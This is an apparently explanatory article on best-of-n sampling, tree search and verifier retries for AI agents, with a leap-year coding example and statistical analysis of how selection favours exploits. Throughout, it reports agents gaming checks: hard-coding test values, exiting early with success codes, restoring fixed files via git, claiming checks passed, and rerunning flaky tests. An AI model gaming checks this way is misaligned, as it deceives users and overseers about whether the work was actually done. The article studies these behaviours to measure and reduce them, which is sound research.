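# Selection within a single agent run: best-of-n sampling, tree search and verifier retries

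## What are best-of-n sampling, tree search and verifier retries, and why call them selection?

Best-of-n sampling, tree search and verifier retries improve an AI model's output without changing the model. A program uses the model to generate several answers or possible next steps, ranks or checks them, and discards most of them. Researchers group these methods under inference-time scaling, which means using extra computation while the model works on a task rather than during training. The methods differ in what they compare (finished attempts, partial attempts or single steps) and in what information later attempts get from discarded ones.

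Best-of-n sampling, tree search and verifier retries work because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Over a task of fifty or a hundred steps, small differences between runs accumulate. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

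An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a coding agent as one that inspects a repository, edits files, runs commands and tests, and revises its work based on the output. The model only produces text. The program around it, called the scaffold, prompts the model, runs its tools and selects which outputs to keep. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the final submission. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) represents a run as a sequence that opens with the task and then alternates between the agent's actions and the output that each action produces.

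Each answer, action or whole attempt that the scaffold chooses among is a candidate, and whatever ranks or accepts candidates is the scorer. The scorer can be a set of unit tests, a validation metric, a reward model trained on examples of good and bad work, or a second language model acting as judge. The judge in *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) reads a task and two complete attempts and grades each on a twenty-letter scale, from A for clear success to T for clear failure. The scaffold then averages all twenty grades, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, so a hesitant B counts for less than a confident one. A scorer that checks whether a candidate is correct, often with a plain pass or fail, is a verifier.

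### One bug and four patches

Take a small Python function, `is_leap(year)`, which should return True for leap years. Its current code is `year % 4 == 0`, meaning that four divides the year. A user reports that the function returns True for 1900, which was not a leap year. The calendar has an exception for century years, and an exception to the exception for those that 400 divides, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. The repository has three visible tests, which the agent can read and run: 2024 must give True, 2023 must give False, 1900 must give False. Four runs might end in these four patches:

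| Patch | Code | Visible tests | Year 2000 | Year 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)` | pass | right | right |
| Half rule | `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0` | pass | wrong | right |
| Special case | `year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900` | pass | right | wrong |
| Broken patch | `year % 100 != 0` | fail on 2023 | wrong | right |

The half rule is an honest mistake, because the model tried to write the general rule and left out its last clause. The special case is different. Suppose the model's reasoning before that patch is roughly that 1900 is the only century year in the tests, so excluding 1900 is enough.

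Both patches are false passes, wrong candidates that the verifier accepts. Only the special case is an exploit, a candidate that satisfies the scorer without doing the intended task. The half rule is a real attempt at the task that fails in a year the tests leave out, while the special case passes because it uses a number copied from the tests. The model's motive doesn't matter. A model could write the special case in good faith after reading the bug report as a complaint about 1900 alone, and it would still be an exploit. Some patches are harder to classify, such as one that excludes 1700, 1800, 1900 and 2100 by hand, and anyone counting exploits has to decide whether to include them. The base rate is the probability that a single unselected sample from the model is an exploit. If a hundred separate runs on this bug, with no selection among them, produce the special case three times, the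 estimated base rate is 3%.

### Verdict, task and intention

The scorer's verdict, the task somebody wanted done, and what the model was trying to do are easy to confuse, but they differ in the leap-year example. Both patches pass the tests. For a program that handles only dates from 1901 to 2099, though, the special case is right every year and the half rule gets 2000 wrong, so the patch with the worse motive is the more useful code.

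Real runs show the same gaps. *AgentLens* (2026), which reviews whole runs instead of end results, notes that an agent can satisfy a binary check through brittle shortcuts, or while skipping required validation or misreporting the final state. Bhandari and colleagues describe a failed run in which the agent checked a report against keys it had made up and printed that all checks had passed. The judging model then chose the action that submitted the work, reasoning that the task was complete and verified. The agent had made an ordinary mistake, which the judging model accepted and the next scorer rejected, and nothing in the account suggests cheating.

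Even a program that passes a mathematical proof can fail to do the intended task. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools prove that code meets a written specification. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan then found models exploiting specifications so weak that a program could provably meet them without doing what was intended. This happened during training, but a scaffold that uses the same proofs to select candidates within a run would face the same weak specifications.

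Intention is the hardest to establish, because the scaffold receives only text, and sometimes only part of it. Among the runs that Bhandari and colleagues list as reward hacking, some restored an already repaired file from the version history with a single git command, and others made the program exit early with a success code. Exiting early looks like a deliberate evasion, but a hurried engineer might also restore the file if nobody had said that the exercise was to write the repair.

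### The procedures

Best-of-n sampling in its plain form compares finished attempts:

1. Start n runs of the same task, each in its own copy of the repository.
2. Let every run finish.
3. Score the n results.
4. Submit the highest-scoring result and delete the others.

*SWE-VERIFIER* points out that the scorer cannot guide the runs, because the choice comes after all n are complete. On the leap-year bug, eight runs might give five full rules, one half rule, one special case and one broken patch. Seven candidates tie on the tests, so the scaffold needs a tie-breaker. It could draw at random, ask a judging model or prefer the shortest patch, which here would pick the special case.

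Turn-level best-of-n moves the choice inside the run:

1. Give the model the task and the record of everything done so far.
2. Draw n candidate actions.
3. Have a selector, often a second language model, pick one.
4. Execute only that action, and add it and its output to the record.
5. Repeat until the agent submits or runs out of time or context.

Bhandari and colleagues drew four or eight candidates per turn and told the selector to choose the one most likely to make correct, genuine progress. They withheld the first model's private reasoning so that the selector would judge only the action. The selector also had to choose before any candidate had run. On the leap-year bug, the first turn's candidates might be to run the tests, open the test file or patch the function straight away. If the selector picks opening the test file, every later candidate comes from a model that has seen the three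 test years.

Beam search and tree search keep several unfinished attempts in competition:

1. Draw several first steps and execute each in its own copy of the environment.
2. Score the partial attempts.
3. Keep the best few (beam search), or continue from the most promising one and hold the others in reserve (tree search).
4. Draw further steps from the surviving branches, going back to a reserved one when the current branch fails.
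5. Stop when a finished attempt passes or the budget runs out.

The scaffold must save and restore earlier states of the environment, which Bhandari and colleagues call impractical in many settings. A sent email, for example, is harder to undo than changes to a folder, which the scaffold can copy beforehand. The scorer also has to score unfinished work. In the example, every branch passes two of the three tests until one of them edits the function, so early on the search needs another guide, such as a judge's opinion of which branch looks promising.

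Population search works on complete candidates over many rounds:

1. Draw a set of candidates and score them.
2. Keep the best several.
3. Put the survivors into the prompt and ask the model for altered or combined versions.
4. Score the new versions against the old ones and repeat.

This suits tasks with a graded score, such as the speed of a program or the accuracy of a trained model. It helps little with three pass-or-fail tests, because the first round already produces perfect scores that later rounds can't improve. But if the maintainers also wanted `is_leap` to run fast and the special case survived round one, round two would start from code that already contains it.

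A verifier retry is a second try after a failed check, and it comes in two forms that behave quite differently. In the independent form the model learns nothing from the failure:

1. Draw one candidate and run the check.
2. If it passes, submit it.
3. If it fails, delete it and start again from the original prompt.

Tan reports that Goedel-Prover, a system that writes machine-checked proofs, sampled up to 25,600 candidates for its hardest problems. When the verifier only passes or fails each patch, retrying independently is best-of-n with an early stop. If the scaffold breaks ties at random, both methods submit a random draw from the patches that pass.

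In the other form the scaffold passes the failure on:

1. Draw one candidate and run the check.
2. If it fails, add the candidate and the error message to the context.
3. Ask for a new version, and repeat until one passes or the budget runs out.

Tan compares this to a programmer working from compiler messages. If an attempt leaves the reported bug in place, the message would be that `is_leap(1900)` returned True where the test expected False. That is a useful clue to the full rule, but it is also enough information to write a special case for 1900.

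Scaffolds often combine these methods. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a system for repairing software at JPMorgan Chase that pairs best-of-n with a stricter form of retrying, in which a revision replaces the old version only if it scores higher and the search otherwise backtracks. The model writes its own tests from the bug report, and the scaffold admits a test only if the unrepaired code fails it. A separate grader, which the search never uses, measures the result. The admission rule excludes empty tests, but it would admit a test requiring False for 1900, which the special case passes.

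Much of the 2026 research on these procedures concerns coding, but *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applies whole-attempt best-of-n to a robotics benchmark and a medical one as well as two coding benchmarks, with the same judging method on all four. Bhandari and colleagues survey systems that choose among candidate actions for agents operating phones, web browsers and graphical interfaces. Whole-attempt best-of-n needs n separate environments, and an agent working on someone's own computer has only one, so Bhandari and colleagues doubt that the method is of much use for such agents outside benchmarks. Turn-level selection needs only one environment, but in their experiments it used 3.6 to 8.7 times the output tokens of an ordinary run. *SWE-VERIFIER* tries to reduce token use by calling the scorer only at selected steps.

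### Variation, retention, inheritance

The word "selection" comes from biology, where it has a strict meaning. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. In scaffolds, these correspond to variation among candidates, differential retention (the scorer keeps some candidates and discards others), and inheritance (what was selected is passed on to later candidates). Lewontin required only a correlation between parent and offspring, not a particular mechanism of inheritance, so text in a prompt or a file on disk can carry inheritance as genes do.

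| Procedure | Variation | Differential retention | Inheritance within the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n over whole attempts | n finished attempts | once, at the end | none |
| Turn-level best-of-n | n possible next actions | at every turn | chosen actions and their effects stay in the context and the files |
| Beam and tree search | partial attempts | at every expansion | new steps grow from surviving branches |
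| Population search | new and rewritten candidates | at every round | survivors go into the next prompt |
| Independent retries | fresh draws, one after another | pass or fail | none |
| Retries with feedback | revisions, one after another | pass or fail | the failed attempt and its error message go into the next prompt |

Two of the six have no inheritance at all, so a biologist would not call them natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the example of children choosing among colored candies. The children select, but no lineage evolves because candies do not reproduce. Cziko, in *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of his book *Without Miracles*, compares this simplest kind of selection to standing before a locked door with ten keys, where the door stays locked if none of them fits. Sengupta makes the same point about agents, that selection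 can only pick among behaviors the frozen model already produces, so it has no correct behavior to pick where the model fails systematically. Best-of-n will not supply the full rule or the special case if no run ever writes it.

Independent retrying resembles another of Cziko's examples, a thief guessing the four-digit code of a stolen bank card, where a wrong guess gives no hint of the right one. But the thief can avoid repeating codes, while a model that starts again from the original prompt has no record of its earlier attempts and may write the same broken patch repeatedly.

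Retries with feedback fit the scheme least well, because they pass on the attempt that failed. Gabora (2013) raised a similar objection to selectionist accounts of Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. She argued that each sketch changed the standards by which Picasso judged the next, so the sketches never formed a generation to select from. The objection applies only partly to a coding agent, because each attempt is shaped by the last but the three tests stay the same. A revised patch also usually keeps most of the previous one, including the parts that worked, which is enough for Lewontin's correlation. The objection is stronger when the agent may rewrite its own tests between attempts.

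In a broader sense, all six procedures can fairly be called selection. In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought, and the growth of knowledge generally, proceeds by "blind variation and selective retention": people produce trials without knowing which will work and keep those that do. *Variations in Variation and Selection* (Bickhard and Campbell, 2003) later treated this as a form of explanation that doesn't need reproduction. For example, gravel collects at the edge of a road because passing tires move stones from everywhere else and leave the ones that land there. A scaffold that retries until a patch passes works the same way, because it replaces patches that fail and keeps the one that passes. Of the six procedures, only those with inheritance can be expected to build one improvement on another. Training adds a channel for inheritance that none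 of the six has, the model's weights.

A language model's proposals are not blind, though. According to *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022), Campbell never defined blindness precisely and did not require variations to be random. Simonton measures the opposite quality, sightedness, as $s = p \cdot u \cdot v$, where $p$ is the probability of producing the idea at the outset, $u$ is how useful it turns out to be, and $v$ is how much its author knew of that usefulness beforehand. Each is between 0 and 1. A random mutation has $v = 0$, so its sightedness is zero. Simonton meant the measure to describe human thought, and it applies only loosely to a sampler. Still, a model trained on a lot of calendar code often produces the full rule, and does so because the rule is right. Bickhard and Campbell would say that such guidance must come from either luck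 or earlier selection, and for a language model the obvious source is training.

The usefulness in that formula depends on who is judging. Campbell called processes that select on behalf of something else "vicarious selection". According to the preface to a memorial issue of Evolution and Cognition (1997), pleasure and pain steer an animal's learning in place of natural selection, which would otherwise have to work by killing the animals that got it wrong. Tests stand in for the user in the same way. A model that has just read the three tests can predict that the special case will pass as reliably as that the full rule will, so its proposals can draw on knowledge of the scorer as well as of the task. The base rate of exploits can therefore shift with the prompt, the difficulty of the honest solution, and how much of the check the model has already read, whereas a mutation rate stays roughly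 constant whatever the environment rewards.

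## If a solution only has to pass a check, does trying more often favour exploits?

When a scaffold retries a single task independently until an answer passes, exploits make up the same share of accepted answers however many tries it allows. Across many tasks, that share usually rises with more tries, because the tasks still failing after many tries tend to be those where honest passes are rare.

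### A single task

Suppose the scaffold retries independently against a fixed check. Let $h$ be the probability that an attempt passes honestly and $e$ the probability that it is an exploit. Exploits pass by definition, so $e$ is the base rate. Leave ordinary false passes aside for now, so that every other attempt fails. For the scaffold to submit an exploit on attempt $k$, the first $k-1$ attempts must fail and attempt $k$ must be an exploit, which has probability $(1-h-e)^{k-1}e$. Adding this up over $N$ attempts gives

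$$P(\text{exploit accepted within } N \text{ tries}) = \frac{e}{e+h}\left[1-(1-e-h)^N\right].$$

The square bracket is the probability that anything passes within $N$ tries. The formula for honest passes is the same, with $h$ in the numerator instead of $e$. Dividing exploits by all accepted answers cancels the bracket, so the exploit share is $e/(e+h)$, which does not depend on $N$.

With $h = 0.30$ and $e = 0.01$, exploits are 3.2% of accepted answers at any number of tries. The check multiplies their share among unselected candidates by 3.2 only because it discards failures, and it raises the share of honest answers by the same factor. More tries change only how often the scaffold submits something, from 31% of the time with one try to 98% with ten.

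This matters most when the model cannot do the task at all. If $h = 0$, every accepted answer is an exploit, and the chance of getting one rises from 1% at one try to 63% at a hundred. With fewer tries, the scaffold would usually have reported a failure, which a user can at least see.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a general formula that also covers ordinary mistakes that pass and correct answers that the check rejects. If $a$ is the probability that a candidate is correct and passes, and $s$ the probability that it passes at all, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

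$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right].$$

The chance of returning a correct answer cannot exceed $a/s$, the share of passing candidates that are correct, however large $N$ gets. In the leap-year example, five of the eight patches were right and seven passed the tests. If those were the true proportions, one try would be right 62.5% of the time and two tries 70.3%. More tries could never raise this above 71.4%, because two in every seven passing patches are wrong. Iyengar also shows that, compared with a check that never accepts a wrong answer, the real check lowers the chance of success by at most $N$ times the rate at which it accepts one, so a weak check may make little difference to a scaffold that makes only a few tries.

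All this assumes that attempts are independent and that the check returns only pass or fail. The results differ when the agent learns from earlier failures or when the check gives graded scores.

### A mixture of tasks

Now suppose the scaffold works through 1,000 tasks. For half of them, $h = 0.30$ and $e = 0.01$, as before. The other half are infeasible, meaning that no honest attempt can pass, but one attempt in a hundred is still an exploit.

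| Tries allowed per task | Honest answers accepted | Exploits accepted on feasible tasks | Exploits accepted on infeasible tasks | Exploit share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 5 | 5 | 6% |
| 10 | 472 | 16 | 48 | 12% |
| 100 | 484 | 16 | 317 | 41% |

Ten tries are enough to get an accepted answer on nearly all the feasible tasks. Later tries therefore add few legitimate answers, but they continue to produce exploits on the infeasible tasks. Of the 281 answers that the scaffold accepts from the 11th try to the 100th, about 270 are exploits. The share of all accepted answers that are exploits would level off at 52% once every infeasible task had produced one.

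Each failure makes it more likely that the task is infeasible. After ten failures the odds are about 37 to 1 that it is, and a pass on the 11th try is an exploit 56% of the time, compared with 6% on the first. A scaffold that stopped after ten tries would lose 12 of 484 honest answers and avoid most of the exploits.

The result depends on exploits being relatively common where honest passes are rare. If exploits occurred only on easy tasks, their share of passing solutions would fall with more tries. For example, with $h = 0.30$ and $e = 0.03$ on half the tasks, and $h = 0.01$ and $e = 0$ on the rest, the share falls from 9% at one try to 6% at a hundred. In practice, exploits seem more likely to be concentrated on hard tasks, since a model may look for another way to pass when it can't find an honest solution.

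Half is a high proportion of infeasible tasks, but benchmarks do contain some. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) cites an estimate by OpenAI that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark for coding agents, are broken. Some of them have tests that reject working code. If 30% of the tasks in the example were infeasible, the exploit share would rise from 5% at one try to 24% at a hundred.

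*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect for false passes on mathematics problems. Rao and colleagues grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted one, then had human experts re-examine a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts judged 28% of solutions wrong when they were accepted after two attempts, 35% after three or four, and 49% after five to eight. When two language models did the same job, the error rate also rose with the number of attempts, but one model found about half as many errors as the experts and the other about a quarter. Rao and colleagues were choosing training examples and concluded that two or three attempts per problem were better than sixteen.

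### The resampling experiments of 2024

The best-known study of this problem is *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). Stroebl and colleagues argued that a weak, cheap model often cannot match a strong one by resampling, or retrying independently, even if the tries are free. Many people had hoped that it could, given enough tries.

Their argument relies on the ceiling from the single-task formula. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time on its first attempt, and 85% of a weak model's answers that pass the tests are right. Even if the weak model retries until every task has a passing answer, it will be right only 85% of the time.

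To test real models, they used two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. Each exercise comes with a few tests, and other researchers had published extended versions of both sets with many more. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the ground truth, so a false pass was a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. They collected at least 200 samples per model for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task.

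The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Many of the weaker models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, however many attempts they made. Poor tests caused much of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed were correct, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on those tasks.

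Iyengar reanalyzed these data and reports that the false-positive rate, the chance that a wrong program passes, rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model's wrong programs are often nearly right. This result is compatible with the earlier finding because the two concern different quantities, and a strong model also writes fewer wrong programs. If Vicuna solved 10% of tasks and GPT-4o 90%, those rates would make 12% of Vicuna's passing programs wrong and only 3% of GPT-4o's. The share of passing programs that are wrong is the relevant figure for deciding whether to trust an accepted answer.

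Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many tries are worth making if a false pass does harm. They scored a correct answer as 1 and no answer as 0, and gave a false pass a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. Across their experiments the best limit was often under ten, and at a high enough penalty it was zero, meaning it was better not to use the model. But for the Code Llama and Command models the false-pass share rose slowly, so many more tries were worthwhile when the penalty was low.

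The reason is the same as in the 1,000-task example. Most HumanEval tasks were either easy or hard for a given model, and the easy ones dropped out after a few tries. An appendix models this with two kinds of task, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In that model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program on each try, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests let through a quarter of all wrong programs. These values imply that a pass on the first try is wrong 16% of the time, a pass on the second 42% and a pass on the third 58%. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the scaffold should stop after two tries.

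Stroebl and colleagues published the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, but the models date from 2024 or earlier and the exercises are very small by current standards. The measured rates and the best numbers of tries are therefore out of date, but the ceiling still holds for any model paired with a check that accepts some wrong answers.

### Mistakes and cheating

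A second study looked at mathematics, where the usual check compares only the final answer with a reference. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) counted a solution as a false positive if its answer was right but its reasoning was flawed. They tested Llama and Qwen models from 2024 on three sets of competition problems, using best-of-n sampling and tree search, and had people read the solutions step by step.

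Accuracy generally rose with more samples whether a program or a person marked the solutions, but the gap between the two persisted at every sample size. On harder problems, a larger share of the right answers came from flawed solutions. The gap affected pass@N most. This measure counts a problem as solved if any of $N$ samples has the right answer, which is what a scaffold would achieve by retrying until the answer matched the reference. Wang and colleagues did not test models trained to reason at length, and the human checking was small in scale.

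Most of the false passes in both studies look like mistakes. Stroebl and colleagues read ten at random and found logic errors, unhandled edge cases and slow code. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. Wang and colleagues describe skipped steps, unjustified assumptions, wrong arithmetic and misread definitions. Some skipped steps may hide a guess, but nothing suggests a deliberate attempt to fool the check. A user who needs only the final number may not mind how the model reached it.

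So these experiments are evidence about false passes in general. The same arithmetic applies to exploits, because it doesn't depend on why a bad candidate passes. But the numbers may be very different for exploits, and neither study gives a value for $e$.

### Rerunning an unreliable test

A scaffold can also rerun the check on the same candidate. A test is called flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, for example because it depends on timing or a network connection. Rerunning a flaky test until it passes is a form of selection that selects among verdicts instead of candidates.

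Rerunning an unreliable test on the same code raises the share of bad answers accepted, even on one task. Suppose half of all candidates are broken, and on each run the test passes correct code 95% of the time and broken code 5% of the time. After one run, 5% of accepted candidates are broken. If the scaffold allows twenty runs and accepts any pass, nearly all the correct code gets through, but so does 64% of the broken code, and the broken share rises to 39%. With unlimited reruns, every candidate eventually passes.

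Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes rerunning a failed test until it passes as best-of-n selection against the noise of one's own infrastructure. She accepts that some reruns are justified, because a test can fail on correct code when a machine runs out of memory. She cites a study by Ge and Zhang of 1,960 open-source Java projects, where developers reran only 3.2% of builds, but about two-thirds of those changed outcome. The developers had presumably picked the failures that looked suspicious, so the two-thirds figure is weak evidence about builds in general. Jarmak's rule is to record every attempt and treat a rerun as legitimate only if the environment differed and the code and test were identical.

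Dismissing a failure because the test is known to be flaky is risky. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023) examined Google's Chromium browser project, which expects developers to investigate a failure only if it recurs in all five reruns. Of 2,343 tests that had revealed a real fault, 897 had also been flaky in some other build. According to *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024), developers who ignored every failure of a flaky test in Chromium would have missed 76% of the real faults.

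Coding agents can rerun flaky tests until a wrong patch passes. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran the same test suite 22 times without changing its patch. It was stuck and eventually failed, but if a test had been flaky, the patch might have passed. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) used a program that looks for signs of flakiness to compared tests written by agents and by people. The average rate of flagged tests was 0.435 for agents and 0.301 for people, though many flagged tests may be stable.

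### How far do better checks help?

Suppose a new check keeps a fraction $b$ of the exploits that used to pass and a fraction $c$ of the honest solutions. On a single task, the ratio of exploits to honest solutions among those that pass changes from $e/h$ to $(b/c)(e/h)$. A check that is harder to pass but rejects the same fraction of both kinds ($b = c$) does not change this ratio.

More tries can also cancel the benefit of a better check, because the chance of accepting an exploit on an infeasible task depends roughly on $e$ times $N$. In the 1,000-task example, cutting $e$ tenfold, to 0.001, would reduce the exploit share at a hundred tries from 41% to 9%. If the scaffold were then allowed a thousand tries because its check was better, the share would rise back to 39%.

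A strict check can lower the success rate when there are few tries. Iyengar describes a language model that reviewed patches on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues. With only one run per issue, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct patches and there were no others to replace them. With four or more runs, a strict threshold helped.

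Taking a majority vote among several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar tested eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Going from one vote to nine made the judges accept 5% more of the wrong answers and only 3% more of the correct ones. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

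Running new checks on the finished work seems more promising. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, divide the job among six language-model roles, with an ordinary program computing the verdict:

1. One role breaks the candidate's account of its work into separate claims.
2. Another lists what the task requires. It sees the task and basic information about the starting files, but nothing the candidate wrote, so a candidate cannot redefine the task as passing the visible tests.
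3. A critic looks for requirements that are missing or too strict.
4. Other roles choose checks, run them on the files the candidate left behind, and review the results.
5. The program combines the results, and withholds a full pass if a necessary check could not run.

The test used 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, with five finished runs of each. The system picked a successful run on 80 tasks, against 74 for *LLM-as-a-Verifier* using the same underlying model. The best possible score was 86, because three tasks had no successful run. Only 36 tasks had both successful and failed runs, and the system picked a successful run on 30 of those, against 24. When runs tied for first place, the task counted if any of them was successful. This favours a system that sorts runs into a few verdicts, because it will tie more often than one with fine-grained scores.

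In two of the six misses, the system approved a failed run because its checks relied on files the agent itself had left behind. In two others, it rejected the only successful run because it read the task too literally.

Sun and colleagues also say that the system caught a case of reward hacking. The task was to compute a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and eigenvector faster than a standard library. The agent wrote a shortcut for two-by-two matrices that is valid in exact arithmetic but fails on some inputs because of rounding. The verifier found a failing matrix after trying 4,083 inputs, while the benchmark checked correctness on just one matrix of each size. This was certainly a false pass, but calling it an exploit is harder to justify because the agent was attempting the real task. Still, the agent kept the shortcut after its own testing had turned up a failure of this kind. The 80-out-of-89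 figure relies on the benchmark's tests being correct, and this case shows that they can be wrong. When an agent used the system during a run, the work took about ten times as long.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, repair the check before anyone relies on it. They first told three leading models to look for ways to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without doing them. The models succeeded on 323, or 16%. Because the models were told to cheat, this result doesn't estimate $e$ in ordinary use, but it does suggest that many tasks offer no easy exploit. If exploits were possible on only 16% of the tasks in the 1,000-task example, the share of exploits at a hundred tries would be about 10% instead of 41%.

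Their repair procedure uses three agents. A hacker looks for an exploit, a fixer changes the check to block it, and a solver does the task honestly to confirm that good work still passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker finds nothing new or the budget runs out. On KernelBench, which asks for fast code for graphics processors, the success rate of publicly known exploits fell from 62% to 0%. For that benchmark the researchers used a single reference solution instead of the solver, and the final check also rejected every honest attempt by the two models they tested. They then used a model to relax the two defenses responsible, after which more than 90% of honest attempts passed and the exploits still failed.

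The gains were smaller on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks. After the repairs, the success rate fell from 39% to 17% for attacks that a stronger model devised itself, and from 50% to 39% for known exploits. But the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. If unprompted exploits were blocked at the same rates, which nobody has tested, the ratio of exploits to honest answers, $b/c$, would halve for the model's own attacks and fall by less than a tenth for known exploits. Some tasks can't be repaired by this method. For example, one asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, and inside the test container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

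## What happens when the highest score wins?

A graded score can rank an exploit above honest solutions to the same task, whereas a pass-or-fail check treats all passing candidates alike. Suppose the maintainers of the leap-year function want the fastest patch that passes the three visible tests. The special case, `year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900`, replaces a division with a comparison, so it should run slightly faster than the full rule. If seven of eight patches pass and one of those is the special case, a scaffold that breaks ties at random submits it one time in seven, while a scaffold that selects by accurately measured speed submits it every time.

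### Where the exploits rank

Suppose the base rate of exploits is 1% and the scaffold submits the highest-scoring of 100 candidates. If exploits always outscore other candidates, the scaffold submits one whenever the hundred include at least one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. If exploits have the same score distribution as other candidates, every candidate is equally likely to win and the probability stays at 1%. Enrichment is therefore 63 in the first case and 1 in the second, with the same model and number of candidates.

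In an intermediate case, every exploit might score exactly at the 90th percentile of the other candidates. An exploit then wins only if the batch contains one and no other candidate scores in the top tenth, which has probability $0.901^n - 0.891^n$.

| Where exploits score | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above all other candidates | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Same distribution as the others | 1% | 1% | 1% |
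| At the others' 90th percentile | 1% | 3.7% | 0.002% |
| Below all other candidates | 1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

In the third row, selecting from a small batch makes exploits more common, but a large batch removes them because it nearly always contains honest work that scores higher. So drawing more candidates is dangerous mainly when honest work can't score as high as an exploit.

Whether an exploit wins depends partly on the kind of score. A count of passed tests has a ceiling that a correct program reaches, so an exploit can only tie with it. Running time has no such ceiling, so a program that looks up stored answers will beat even the best program that computes them. On a hard task, where nearly all legitimate attempts fail half the tests, an exploit that passes them all has little competition even though the score has a ceiling.

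### The winner's curse

Exploits are an extreme case of a general problem. Any imperfect score is the sum of a candidate's true quality and some error. The candidate with the highest score tends to be good, but the scorer also tends to have overrated it. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and overpays. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) applies the idea to best-of-n sampling.

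The curse doesn't always make selection harmful. Suppose each candidate's score is its quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of a hundred candidates then has an average score of about 3.5, half of it quality and half error. Its average quality of about 1.8 is still much better than a typical candidate's, which is 0. A perfect scorer would pick a candidate with an average quality of about 2.5.

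This holds for any amount of normal error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if $X$ is quality and $Z$ is independent normal error, each extra point of score brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of quality. The fraction is always positive, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. They show that nearly the same is true when the error stays within a narrow range. If true quality falls as n grows, the errors must be of some other kind.

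Rare large errors can make the winner worse as n grows. If a scorer is exact except that it overrates one candidate in a hundred, chosen at random, by ten standard deviations, the winner's average quality rises to 1.54 at n = 25, falls to 0.82 at n = 250, and returns to about 1.5 by n = 1,000. A batch of 25 usually contains no overrated candidates. A batch of 250 usually contains two or three, and the scaffold picks the best of those instead of the best of all 250. A batch of 1,000 contains about ten, and the best of ten is fairly good.

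Quality recovers in this example only because all the large errors are the same size. Suppose errors instead have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If the probability of an error above $z$ is $1/z^2$, the largest error is typically about 38 among a thousand candidates and about 1,200 among a million. The best quality rises only from 3.2 to 4.9. The winner is almost always the candidate with the largest error, so its quality is close to that of a random draw.

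Khalaf and colleagues credit *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) with showing that heavy-tailed errors can also make training fail, even when a penalty keeps the trained model close to the original. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If a program can end a speed benchmark early, the benchmark's errors are closer to heavy-tailed than to normally distributed, because the measured speed-up can be almost any size.

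### Two limits on selection

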